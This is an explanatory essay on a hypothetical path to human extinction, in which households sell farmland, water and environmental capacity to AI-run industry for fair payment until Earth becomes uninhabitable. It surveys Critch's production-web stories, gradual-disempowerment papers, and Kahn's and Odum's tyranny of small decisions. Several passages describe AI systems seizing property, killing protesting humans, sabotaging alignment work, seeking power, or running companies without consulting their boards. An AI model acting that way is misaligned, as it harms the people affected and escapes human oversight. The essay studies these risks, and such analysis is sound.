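# How small, compensated concessions to AI-run industry could add up to an uninhabitable Earth

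## The scenario and where it comes from

In one hypothetical scenario, humans go extinct because they sell the conditions that make the Earth habitable, piece by piece, to industry run by artificial intelligence (AI), at prices every seller accepts. Most other accounts of extinction through AI involve machines seizing control or people using them as weapons. The scenario combines old economic ideas, about costs that bargains impose on outsiders and small choices that add up, with stories that AI researchers have published since about 2020.

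In a hypothetical farming district, four hundred households live above a shrinking aquifer. A company with no human staff wants the fields for solar panels and the water for cooling, and offers each household fifteen years of farm income. They talk it over and accept. They move to town, live better than before, and buy food grown elsewhere. The lost harvest is a negligible share of the world's supply, and the new plant adds a negligible amount of heat. A thousand other districts get similar offers and accept for the same reasons. The company keeps its side of every contract, but at some point the remaining farms no longer grow enough food, or heat and pollution ruin them, and nobody can clear the industrial plants and restore the soil in time.

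### Terms

A *concession* is one local sale or permission that lets industry use land, water, air or heat capacity (room to release waste heat) in return for payment. The buyers are *AI-run industry*, meaning firms in which AI systems and robots make the decisions and do the production, with little or no human labour. *Habitability* means the physical conditions that let a human population feed itself and survive on Earth. The *habitability threshold* is the total of concessions beyond which those conditions fail and nobody can restore them in time. A single total is a simplification, because there is no obvious unit for adding a hectare of wheat to a tonne of toxic waste.

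Two more terms come from economics. A seller's *reservation price* is the lowest payment that leaves them no worse off for selling. Importantly, this compares a world with the sale to a world without it, holding everybody else's sales fixed. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a deal that falls on people who are not party to it. Data centres already provide a mild example. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists their water and electricity use among the externalities that a tax on AI might target, noting that demand for AI is widespread and distant while the costs fall disproportionately on nearby communities and low-income residents. The harm is hard to measure even at this scale, because it depends on the local grid and water supply, and because AI shares its buildings with ordinary cloud computing.

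### The argument in five premises

1. **An AI-run firm gains from each concession it buys.** The doubt here is about motive: why such firms would keep buying once they have plenty, and why they would pay when they might simply take.
2. **Each seller receives at least their reservation price.** Three things could go wrong with this. The price may leave out costs that matter, the buyer may get consent by playing sellers off against each other, and a seller who is right to accept every single offer may still regret the total.
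3. **Each concession adds a little damage that everyone shares.** This needs the damage to pile up across many separate deals, where it might instead stay local or fade.
4. **The accumulated damage has a lethal threshold.** Whether it does is a matter for physics and biology, and "lethal" has to mean lethal to everyone, which is a far higher bar than ruinous.
5. **No one decides on the total.** People do sometimes notice a shared limit and stop short of it, and governments can write rules that stop them. Experiments and past land sales are the evidence on the noticing; the rules need their own examination.

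If premises 1 and 2 hold, every sale has a willing buyer and a willing seller. Each concession does some damage, and people cannot survive once the total damage exceeds a threshold that no contract includes. The economist Alfred Kahn called this general pattern the tyranny of small decisions, and it does not depend on AI.

The five premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because there must also be enough for sale for the sum to reach *T*. The process may stall if the owners of some critical stretch of farmland refuse to sell at any price and that land can feed a surviving population. But refusing protects a farm only from losing its own soil and water, not from heat or poison coming from neighboring land.

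### The AI stories behind it

No published work seems to argue for all five premises together. The best-known precursor is a set of stories by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells roughly the same story several times, changing who or what fills each role. In the first, software meant to assist managers turns out to do nearly all of their job. Companies that rely on it outcompete others, and the most automated ones, in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, start trading heavily with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that can run without outside input.

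Software and robots then replace the web's human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages. Goods are abundant and cheap, which makes it nearly impossible to bring a legal case against the companies, because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too necessary for meeting everyone's basic needs, to shut down. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which machines don't need, gradually run out.

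In the other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate and keep up, or countries with loose rules boom while strict ones relax their rules or lose significance. The ending is the same in each. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which drives events regardless of who performs each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. This idea is the closest in the AI literature to premise 5. Since no single company decides the outcome, fixing or removing any one of them would change little.

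Critch writes much less in the post about payment. The retirement packages pay people to leave their jobs. In the fastest version, automated organisations transform the economy within about two years and buy, among other things, controlling shares in major real estate companies. They also build thousands of free solar-powered houses, and when housing prices fall, they give many homeowners cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to head off demands for regulation. Self-copying factories later begin to cover the Earth's surface, but Critch doesn't say whose land they stand on or whether anyone sold it.

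One reader who admired Critch's 2021 post objected that nearly all of its versions of the scenario assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. The reader pointed out that big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can revolt. The objection seems fair, and it also applies to premise 1, since a firm that can survive being inefficient can also survive leaving an aquifer alone. Other readers doubted that firms with obedient AI would stop serving their human shareholders.

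Farmland has a more definite role in a later paper, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which sorts hypothetical killings of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended them. In its unintentional case, language models take over business correspondence by 2026 and humanoid robots become common from 2027. Some jurisdictions grant robots legal rights. In 2030 fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, and robots soon do most of the world's producing and consuming, leaving humans a minority of consumers and voters. Then, in one region after another, land earns more when used for solar panels and other machine infrastructure than for crops. Food supplies shrink, and in some places pollution that poisons people but not machines rises. Humans protest without effect, machines kill the ones who turn violent,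 and most of the rest starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not as a forecast.

This is close to the farming district. The one large difference is that nobody describes what the owners of the fields received. The people in this story starve partly because they are too poor to outbid machines for food. Well-paid sellers could bid, and as food grew scarce they would push up its price. Growing food would then earn more, which would discourage further sales of farmland. So adding compensation makes the path to extinction harder to explain, and the explanation has to rely more on shared physical damage that no amount of the sellers' money can undo.

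Both of these stories are about depletion and displacement, with compensation at most in the background. So is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes AI systems outcompeting people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable in a booming economy. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, where people stay wealthy in absolute terms but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. People who sell concessions would look relatively disempowered right up to the threshold, which is part of why the danger would be easy to miss.

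### The bargain

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts describes the deal most clearly in the short essay *Misalignment and misuse* (2020). A businessman called Bob is deciding whether to adopt an AI system that plans business strategy, which will determine whether his company thrives or struggles. Bob suspects that if this sort of thing continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace thinks he probably doesn't hesitate, just as businesses don't hesitate to run petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be catastrophic in the distant future. Bob gets his business and the AI gets the future, which both prefer to the alternative, but the rest of the world loses.

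Grace uses the case to show that the usual labels for AI disasters fit badly. It looks like misuse, since Bob chose the outcome knowingly, but it also requires a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what people want) and perhaps an accident by the legislators who let the decision fall to Bob. Bob can see roughly where things are heading and the deal still looks good to him. This matters for the concession argument because it suggests that warning sellers about the combined effect of their concessions might not stop them.

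But Bob isn't selling land or water, and he'll be dead long before the harm occurs. In Grace's example, the people who lose are in the future or have a claim on distant resources that Bob neither owns nor cares about. A household that sells its aquifer has to keep living on the same planet as the buyer, possibly within the same few decades. That gives it a much stronger reason than Bob has to care about the total effect of such sales, though its own sale still barely changes it.

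### Damage that builds up

The "accumulative" hypothesis in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) closely resembles premises 3 and 4. The paper contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with a series of smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience until some triggering event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. This pattern of gradual damage followed by collapse matches the scenario, but the disruptions are mostly social, so the hypothesis gives no independent reason to think that a physical threshold exists or that industry could reach it.

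Economists have written down a version with no threshold at all. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that if machines run the economy and do nothing to limit the danger, the risk of extinction rises with output. In one specification the hazard rate, which is the chance of extinction per unit of time for a humanity that has survived so far, is

*m*(*t*) = *ε* log *C*(*t*),

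where *C* is consumption and *ε* sets how dangerous growth is. If consumption grows at a steady rate *g* from a starting level *C*₀, this becomes *ε*(log *C*₀ + *gt*), a straight line sloping upwards. There is no cliff, and each addition to output makes extinction slightly more likely. Someone who doubts that the Earth has a sharp limit could therefore swap premise 4 for a rising risk and keep most of the argument. The formula is an assumption that Growiec and Prettner make in order to compare futures. They didn't estimate it from pollution or climate data.

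### Why anyone would pay

These sources match the farming district least closely on payment. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an AI economy growing alongside a human one on a finite planet, and notes that the two may conflict over energy, land and minerals. Sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property rights and capture all physical capital, leaving people with whatever income it chose to allow, potentially none. The paper's policy analysis assumes that this doesn't happen.

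The concession argument makes a similar but stronger assumption, that property rights survive and the machines respect them throughout. This premise is generous, but it isolates a problem. If people could lose the Earth even when every contract was honest and every payment arrived, then protecting human property would not be enough to protect human life. AI-run firms that simply took what they wanted would also be a real danger, but a different one, which the economics of consent does little to explain.

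### Critch's estimate

Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, estimates the probability of a broader process that would include such sales. He gives a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and goes extinct as a result. He sees "an additional 50% chance" that people survive that stage, gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI, and die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination of these. If humanity survives the first danger, the chance of the second is therefore about 77%. He places 40 of the 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

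These are one author's judgements, and the post contains no model that produces the 50%. The figure also includes wars, so it is not the probability that paid concessions kill everyone.

Critch calls the process "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans". He expects somewhere between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the replacement of humanity, out of shortsightedness, dislike of the species, or a belief that machines are its rightful children, and to gain power while it happens. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, a narrow sample of humanity. Consent in the farming district is different, because the households above the aquifer need not hold any of these views and might reasonably take the money even if the idea of extinction horrified them.

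## How small decisions add up to an outcome nobody chose

The households above the aquifer decide whether to sell it, but nobody ever asks them whether the Earth should stay habitable. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, described this kind of gap in a 1966 article, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, using the loss of Ithaca's passenger trains as his example.

### The trains to Ithaca

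According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, the railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in the 1950s. Trains ran in all weathers, but they were slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when the weather was good. The Lehigh Valley Railroad still had to keep trains ready for bad days, with only the remaining fares to pay for them.

When the line's best-known train, the Black Diamond, made its last run in May 1959, it carried only a "motley smattering" of customers, according to The Evening Times' *The Black Diamond Dies* (1959), and the conductor thought this about normal. Although Futility Closet dates the end of the service to that month, *Lehigh Valley Railroad Passenger Service Discontinuances*, a list posted on a railway forum, shows that the company moved another train, the Maple Leaf, onto the Ithaca branch two weeks later and ran it until 3 February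 1961. The large decision came that week. A federal regulator had ruled that the company could stop its passenger trains at once, and the company's president announced that all of them would stop running that Friday, according to *On this date*.

Travellers had made thousands of choices about single trips, and each traveller was right to think that one more drive would not decide whether trains ran next year. The railway then made one decision about the whole service, and it was right that the fares didn't cover the cost. Kahn's general point was that if a hundred customers each choose *x*, the market may deliver *X*, which is a hundred times *x*, but it doesn't follow that they would have voted for *X*.

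### What "small" means

According to Kahn, a decision can be small in size, scope or time perspective, and the traveller's was small in all three. One fare was trivial compared with the cost of running a line. The traveller was choosing between train and car for a single journey, not whether the town would have trains. The traveller was also thinking only a day ahead, while the railway had to plan years ahead.

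A decision can be small in this sense and still be large for the person making it. Kahn's list of customers' decisions runs from a candy bar to a house, and even the house is usually small compared with the decisions of the businesses that supply it. So the farming district still fits, although selling the farm is probably the largest transaction of a household's life. The household may think hard and look decades ahead, but it will be thinking about its own income, and more care over that won't make the contract account for the world's remaining farmland.

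### Two ways to miss what people want

Kahn's article distinguishes two failures that can produce this result. In one, people want a service to stay available but have no way to pay for its availability. Someone who rarely takes the train may still value knowing that it will run in a blizzard (economists call this option value), but the railway sells only journeys. In his textbook *The Economics of Regulation*, Kahn suggested a hypothetical test in which each resident asks how much they would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. If they would have pledged more than they spent on fares, the closure was to that extent a market failure.

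It helps to add the railway's costs to this test. Let *P* be the town's total yearly spending on fares, *V* the most that its residents would together have pledged, and *C* the yearly cost that the railway saves by closing. Small decisions destroy something worth keeping when

*P* < *C* < *V*.

Suppose ten thousand residents spend an average of $5 a year on fares but would have pledged $12 to keep the trains, which cost $80,000 a year to run. Fares bring in $50,000, so the railway closes a service that was worth $120,000 to the town. If the trains cost $150,000, closing the service would be the right decision, however sad people were about it. Even at $80,000, a pledge drive might fail, because each resident would prefer the neighbours to pay.

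The other failure is a lack of information. A traveller could have worked out from the railway's accounts that the line was in danger, but it was sensible not to, because the work would have taken hours and could only have changed how the traveller got to New York that week. Living Economics, a teaching site, classes a lack of information as a market imperfection, along with a poor range of products to choose from.

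Publicity could fix the second failure but not the first. A well-informed traveller still has no way to pay for the line to stay available, and still knows that one ticket won't save it. Concessions would have the same problem even if scientists published a daily running total of them.

Small choices can also change people's later options, which Living Economics treats as the more important part of Kahn's argument. As passengers left the railways, capital and good managers became harder to attract, the trains got worse, and driving made even more sense. The Black Diamond fits this pattern. The railway took off its dining car between Wilkes-Barre and Buffalo in 1955 and removed the parlour car in the train's last months, leaving a café lounge and a single coach besides the baggage and mail cars. Some of the company's coaches dated from 1911 and had seats that didn't recline (Simon, 2017, *Passenger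 Trains of the Lehigh Valley Railroad*). People who drove in 1959 were turning down that train, so their choice is weak evidence about whether they would have wanted a good one.

### Marshes and canals

Odum (1982) applied Kahn's idea to the environment in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Nobody planned the loss. People converted hundreds of small tracts, and nobody asked how much marsh the two states should keep. Odum thinks the public would probably have supported preservation if asked. This is plausible, but he cites no poll.

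His account of the Florida Everglades is similar. People kept adding one more drainage canal, road, retirement village or well for Miami's drinking water. Together these reduced the flow of surface water into the national park, made droughts worse and encouraged unnaturally hot fires, and in 1982 Odum could not see how to reverse the damage. The Everglades are a less pure example than the marshes because canals and highways are usually public works, so some of the people making these decisions probably had a wider view than a family selling a plot.

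Premise 5, that no one decides on the total, holds for the marshes but not for Ithaca. The railway and its regulator considered Ithaca's whole passenger service, and their mistake, if they made one, was to go by fares that left out part of what the trains were worth. Nobody made a comparable decision about the marshes as a whole. The habitability argument depends on premise 5, so Odum's cases support it more directly than Kahn's own.

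Odum also argues that officials don't step in because higher agencies get tangled in their own procedures and leave matters to lower levels by default, and because a planner finds it much easier to rule on one tract than to make a policy for a coast. He lists without discussing two further examples, the loss of prime farmland and the misuse of groundwater. Farmland and groundwater are what the farming district sells. None of his cases ran to completion on the scale that the extinction argument requires, and half the marsh was still there in 1970.

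### Perhaps people got what they wanted

An economist might reply that people's choices show what they want, an idea called revealed preference. On this view, the money Ithacans spent on petrol is better evidence of what they wanted than the dismay they expressed, which required no sacrifice. The idea seems to fit concessions even better than trains, because every seller signed a contract and took a payment.

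A choice reveals a preference only among the options on offer, and nobody in Ithaca was offered ten more years of trains for $12 a year on condition that the neighbours paid too. A person can consistently prefer driving today, given that the trains will run anyway, and also prefer a town with trains to one without.

Experimental evidence shows that the two preferences can conflict. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured how much college students value TikTok and Instagram, using incentives for truthful answers. The students gained from having a platform by the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use of it as given. When the researchers also counted the platform's harm to people who don't use it, the gain became a loss. Active users can therefore keep using a platform that they would prefer didn't exist.

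A reservation price has the same limitation, because a household also sets it taking everybody else's sales as given. A household that accepts fifteen years of farm income prefers selling to being one of the few that held out, but it might still prefer that nobody sold. The parallel is imperfect because being the only student off a platform is unpleasant in itself, while a household that keeps its farm may be comfortable. So the experiments show that the economist's inference can fail, but not how often it would fail for land.

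Still, the objection holds whenever people would also have refused to pay for the whole thing, which in the notation above means that *V* is less than *C*. Ithaca may be such a case. In the textbook, Kahn's evidence that people would have pledged more than they spent was introspection about his own wishes. When Odum retold the story, those wishes were attributed to a majority of the town's inhabitants. The empty coaches don't settle the question, because people who value a train as a standby mostly don't ride it. But Simon notes that rival railways ran faster and more comfortable trains to most of the major cities, so perhaps most residents would have pledged very little. Ithaca illustrates the mechanism well, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism did any harm there.

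Living Economics describes a thought experiment that has the same difficulty. An alien offers humanity a vehicle that lets people travel at 60 to 80 miles an hour, in exchange for 40,000 lives a year, global warming, decaying inner cities, endless commuting and sprawl. It isn't absurd to think that most people would have accepted, though the reader is supposed to hesitate. If they would have, a century of individual car purchases only produced the outcome they would have voted for.

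The objection can also succeed because correcting the market does more harm than leaving it alone. Joskow and Noll, two economists who knew Kahn, write in *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917‐2010* that he always thought markets were imperfect but believed that policies meant to improve them often made things worse. His work on natural gas gave him reason to believe this. He devised an elegant scheme of price ceilings, low for old gas and high for new. The federal regulator adopted it, but it became "a practical nightmare" because buyers further down the line paid a blend of the two prices. Gas price regulation as a whole led to serious shortages. Kahn later ran the board that regulated American airlines, pushed to free their fares and routes, and defended the result for the rest of his life.

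These points carry much less weight when the outcome is extinction. Hardly anyone would knowingly exchange everybody's life for a good price on a farm, and a gas shortage is bearable by comparison. But the objection is somewhat stronger if the danger is a matter of odds. In Growiec and Prettner's version, there is no threshold and the risk rises slowly with output, so the choice is between a richer world with a slightly higher chance of extinction each year and a poorer, safer one. People accept similar trades with cars. If they understood the risk and would have voted for it, then the small decisions didn't lead them to an outcome they would have rejected, though future generations and anyone who would have voted no could still complain.

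### How this differs from the tragedy of the commons

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) describes a better-known way for sensible individuals to ruin something together. He pictures a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. This can work for centuries while war, poaching and disease limit the numbers of people and animals. Once those checks weaken, each herdsman still gains by adding another cow, because he keeps all the profit while everyone shares the damage to the grass. The herds grow until they destroy the pasture.

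Ownership can solve Hardin's problem. His encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the Commons* describes satellite photographs from 1974 that showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa. The patch was a fenced private ranch with plenty of grass. The owners had divided it into five parts and moved their animals each year, so every part rested for four years. Nomads' herds had stripped the ground outside the fence, which nobody owned.

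In the farming district, every field and well already has an owner, who can refuse to sell and is paid for agreeing. These owners have a strong incentive to look after their land, but they sell it because the offer is worth more to them than the harvest. More private property would not help, because the sales depend on owners having the right to sell.

The two patterns overlap. Nobody owns the climate, so everyone shares the harm from a concession's waste heat and drifting pollution, just as all the herdsmen share the loss of grass in Hardin's example. A critic could fairly call that part of the argument a tragedy of the commons that begins with a sale. But the sale changes the feedback. A herdsman's extra cow earns him less as the grass thins, which gives him some reason to stop. An AI-run firm doesn't need grass, so its offers need not fall as the land around it gets worse, and they may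 look more attractive to a farmer whose harvests are failing.

### What the habitability case adds

Ithacans stopped taking the train because driving was more pleasant, not because anyone paid them to. A buyer with money can also win over people who wouldn't give something up on their own, by raising the offer until someone who loves the farm agrees to leave it. The process then no longer depends on people being careless or finding their choices trivial. Sellers can also use the money to repair some of what they lose, except where money can't undo the damage. A town could hire buses, for example, and a state could buy back marshes.

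The Ithaca trains also had a threshold, since the railway dropped the whole service when fares fell too far below costs. In the habitability case, however, crossing the threshold kills the people who made the choices, which ought to make them more careful. Call the single sale that takes the total past the habitability threshold the *pivotal concession*. A household that knew it held the pivotal concession would no longer be making a small decision. It would be deciding whether everyone, itself included, should die, and it would presumably refuse any sum. The argument therefore works only if the pivotal concession looks like all the others when the household signs, either because nobody knows where the threshold lies or because the damage arrives years after the sale.

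Extinction would also be irreversible. Ithaca kept its roads and buses, and a railway could in principle have tried passenger trains again. The Everglades were harder to repair, but people were still there to attempt it. Kahn and Odum could both start from a loss that people had lived to regret and work out how it happened, and the regret was part of their evidence that nobody had wanted it. Extinction would leave no one to regret it, so people would have to recognise the pattern beforehand, while most of the sales still looked like good deals.

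## Why AI-run firms would keep buying, and paying

Nobody paid the people of Ithaca to stop taking the train, but the farming district example requires a firm that wants the land and water enough to pay fifteen years of farm income for them. The firm must still want more after thousands of similar purchases, and it must keep paying even when it may be strong enough to take land and water without paying.

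### Demand without human customers

A bakery's demand for flour is limited by how much bread people want to eat, but the firms in Critch's production web mostly sell to one another. A robot maker needs steel, the steel mill needs robots and electricity, and the power company needs steel and robots. Each firm builds another plant whenever the plant would earn more than it costs, and every new plant adds to the demand for the other firms' products. Expansion stops when an input runs short or the owners decide to spend the proceeds on something else.

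Land and energy are the obvious inputs to run short. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, writes the output of an economy as

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ,

where *L* is labour (human and artificial), *K* is machinery and buildings, *W* is land, *A* is the level of technology, and the three exponents add up to one. Investment can increase *L* and *K*, because firms can build more computers and robots, but it can't increase *W*.

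Barnett uses the formula to study wages, but it also implies a rent for land. In a competitive market, the rent on a hectare equals the output it adds, *cY*/*W*. If *c* is 0.05, technology stays the same, and both *L* and *K* grow a thousandfold, output rises about 700-fold, and so does the rent that firms will pay for the same field. Firms therefore have more reason to buy as the machine economy grows.

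Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. With enough AIs bidding for land, food could become too expensive for someone living on wages alone. He does not predict that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

Land was also this important before industrialisation. *The Economics of Transformative AI* points out that it was the most important input, and that human labour was fairly dispensable because an extra worker produced about as much as he ate. Landowners did much better than labourers then. The sellers of concessions own land, so they start with the same advantage.

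Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages. In his model, computing power grows without limit, unconstrained by a fixed supply of land. People earn what it would cost to do their work by computer, which on average is more than they earned before AGI. But total output keeps growing while wages don't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers. If rents follow output, as in Barnett's formula, people on a constant wage would still eventually be outbid for farmland, and whether they could afford food would depend on who owns the computers.

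### What it costs to hold back

If one firm declines to buy an aquifer, a rival can buy it the next day, so the first firm loses the site and the farmland still disappears. The economist James Miller makes a similar point about AI workers in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*. An employee who thinks the work may kill everyone achieves little by quitting, because the company hires someone nearly as good. A commenter asked whether this also excuses a chief executive, who controls far more resources. Almost any bidder has the same excuse when several want the same field.

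How much a firm loses by holding back is a separate matter, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it is very little. In an exchange with Critch in 2021, he imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that owner's share of it will have fallen by about half. Simple compounding gives an even smaller loss. If the economy grows by a factor *G*, and an owner grows at a fraction *f* of the average rate, the owner's share changes by a factor of

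*G*ᶠ⁻¹.

With *G* = 10,000 and *f* = 95/99, this is about 0.69, so the owner loses a little under a third.

The same formula applies to a firm that spares farmland. If this slows its growth rate by a tenth, its share falls to 40% of what it was, but the firm is still about 4,000 times its original size. If it halves the growth rate, the share falls to 1% of what it was. The competitive penalty is therefore fairly mild when restraint slows growth slightly, and severe when it slows growth a lot. Sparing farmland would probably slow industry as a whole only slightly, since crops cover only about a tenth of the world's land, but it may greatly slow a firm whose best site is above the aquifer.

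Critch agreed that supporting humans costs little in the long run. He worried about an early scramble, in which organisations that care only about power grow a bit faster than the rest, and their rivals copy them to keep up. Christiano asked why people who care about human welfare couldn't invest just as hard and spend the money differently later. Critch answered that the easiest way to do that would be to fund or imitate the organisations that don't care. This seems plausible for a few years of rapid growth, but it's harder to believe it would continue until people ran out of food.

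### Cheaper places to build

A firm that wants sunlight and space could also go to the desert, where there are fewer people to pay. The Sahara covers about nine million square kilometres. If solar panels covered half of it and delivered an average of 40 watts per square metre, they would supply 180 terawatts, roughly nine times humanity's present energy use. An industry that started at present use would need that much after about 74 years if it grew at 3% a year, or after just over three years if it doubled every year. So deserts are a much better answer to premise 1 in a slow-growing economy than in the fast-growing ones AI researchers tend to imagine.

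Cheap land also saves a firm little. Suppose a hectare of farmland costs $15,000 and the solar plant on it costs $600,000. Using free desert instead would save less than 3% of the total, and a longer power line or a shortage of cooling water could easily cost more than that. The firm will prefer the farm as long as the extra price of the land is less than the extra cost of building in the desert.

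That extra cost also limits what farmers can get for their land. If building in the desert costs an extra $60,000 per hectare, the households above the aquifer could get up to four times the market price, but the firm would go elsewhere if they asked for more. So the desert protects only the farms of households that would refuse even four times the market price. A family willing to leave for double would probably sell.

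The oceans offer plenty of cooling, though salt water and storms damage machinery. Nobody owns the high seas, so a firm that moved there would have no seller to pay, but it could still poison fisheries or add to the damage that everyone shares. This case would be closer to Hardin's pasture than to the farming district, but it would be no safer.

Space would relieve the pressure more completely, because solar plants in orbit could get nearly constant sunlight and release most of their waste heat away from the Earth. But this would help only if building in space became cheap before firms had bought too much farmland. Barnett's illustration of how food could become scarce refers to the limited land in the whole solar system. If firms could easily build on other planets, that kind of scarcity might be a very long way off. The concession scenario requires scarcity on Earth much sooner, so it depends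 on space remaining expensive or slow to reach while machine industry grows quickly on Earth.

### Paying or taking

A firm that can cover half a desert with solar panels can probably evict four hundred households. One way to write its choice is that it pays when

*P* < *F* + *πD*,

where *P* is the price of the land, *F* is the cost of taking it by force, *π* is the chance that others retaliate, and *D* is what the firm would lose if they did. *D* could be very large. The firm relies on courts and land registries to protect its own plants from rivals, and suppliers may not trust a buyer that robs farmers. So it might pay out of pure self-interest, without caring about the farmers at all.

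But firms might create a separate legal order that protects their property from one another and leaves people out. Then *π* would be close to zero. The price of farmland would also rise as less of it remained and the last owners held out, so firms would be most tempted to seize land when the habitability threshold is closest.

Miller's essay on the race to build superintelligent AI compares a bakery whose noise bothers its neighbours with one whose smoke covers a city. The noisy bakery can pay its neighbours or give them free bread, but the smoky one can't negotiate with everybody. A commenter connected this to the Coase theorem, the idea that people can resolve an externality by bargaining if property rights are strong and the costs of bargaining are low. The commenter thought property rights weren't strong enough in the case of AI, since governments tend to collapse eventually, and an AI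 takeover could crush them and take everything. Miller agreed that property rights are too weak to solve the problem.

The commenter's remedy was to strengthen them. This would help the households above the aquifer get paid, but it would not stop the sales. The second condition fails in their case because a bargain over the damage that everyone shares would have to include billions of people who own no part of the aquifer.

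If property rights fail first, people lose their land without compensation, and extinction might come sooner. Owners who expect seizure have a reason to sell while they can still get something for their land, which could speed up the purchases.

### Honest firms that don't care whether people live

The scenario needs firms that keep every contract but don't value human survival for its own sake. This is a strange combination, since a developer who taught an AI to honour contracts would presumably also have tried to teach it not to kill people. One possible explanation is that a broken contract is easy to detect and punish, while no single land purchase kills anyone. Human companies can behave like this too, obeying the law while emitting all the pollution it allows.

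*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes responding to Kulveit and his co-authors, gives a reason to doubt that such halfway alignment would last. While the danger built up, millions of superintelligent AIs could spend years working on alignment (getting AI to do what people want) at more than 100 times human speed. Reasonably well-aligned AIs would help to align their successors better, while badly aligned ones might sabotage the work and seek power, in which case the more likely danger would be that AIs seize control.

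The notes allow for two exceptions. AIs might not seek power but also not care about helping people solve the problem, or people might know how to align AI with human interests and choose not to. Either situation would have to last as long as the sales continued, perhaps for decades, which is unlikely but not impossible.

### The shareholders want to live

In the discussion below *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Christiano objected that companies have owners, who need to eat. An aligned firm might be fully automated, trade mostly with other machines and produce as efficiently as possible, but its profits would still belong to its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI should work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano asked at which decision the firm stops serving its owners.

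Critch replied with a story about a company whose automated chief executive at first consults the board regularly. The consultations slow the company down, and rivals have stopped holding them, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without asking. It warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this. Every board would prefer that all the companies slowed down, but they fail to agree on it, partly because antitrust law discourages such deals between competitors.

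Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. One to the power of a million is still one, whereas 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The comparison applies only if small failures multiply and nobody corrects them along the way, which an opponent would dispute. Christiano thought that an AI that keeps its owner happy day to day while leading them towards death is a central example of misalignment, not a slight imperfection.

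Paid concessions suggest another answer, in which firms still do what their owners want. Suppose a hundred people own all the world's industry in equal parts, each through a separate firm. A new plant earns its owner $10 million and does $50 million of damage, which all hundred bear equally. The owner comes out $9.5 million ahead, so an obedient AI would recommend building it. But if every owner builds one, each earns $10 million and bears $50 million of damage.

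Christiano could reply that a hundred people with superintelligent advisers should be able to agree to stop. He and Critch then disagree mostly about bargaining. Critch expected humanity to fail at it without new research on how AI-run organisations can reach fair and transparent agreements. Christiano thought obedient AIs could help their owners negotiate, and that competition was too weak to override human values unless alignment itself turned out to be hard.

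The number of owners matters a lot. With only two, each would bear $25 million of damage from a plant that earns $10 million, so neither would build it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that if people solve alignment, the likely danger is extreme concentration of power among humans. That would be terrible for most people, but it would make this route to extinction less likely if the owners share the damage.

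They might not share it. The same notes suggest that, at worst, powerful people could retreat to a bunker, or upload their minds to computers, while fierce competition continues outside. An owner with a good bunker has less reason to protect farmland. If the bunker works, some people survive, so the result is a catastrophe for nearly everyone but not extinction.

### When institutions no longer need people

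The shareholder objection assumes that owning a company will still mean controlling it. Kulveit and colleagues explain how ownership and other forms of human control could become ineffective without anyone planning it. Economies and states have served people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People can also vote or refuse to buy things, but these powers may weaken once machines do the work and companies that still wait for human decisions fall behind. Money then influences politics and culture in ways that make it easier to leave people out of the economy.

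People who own land are a partial exception. A household above an aquifer has something AI-run firms would pay for even if nobody wants its labour. When it sells, it trades this advantage for money whose value depends on institutions that now need the household a little less.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic part of this account. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, their numbers could grow so quickly that competition drives wages down to the cost of running the AIs. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

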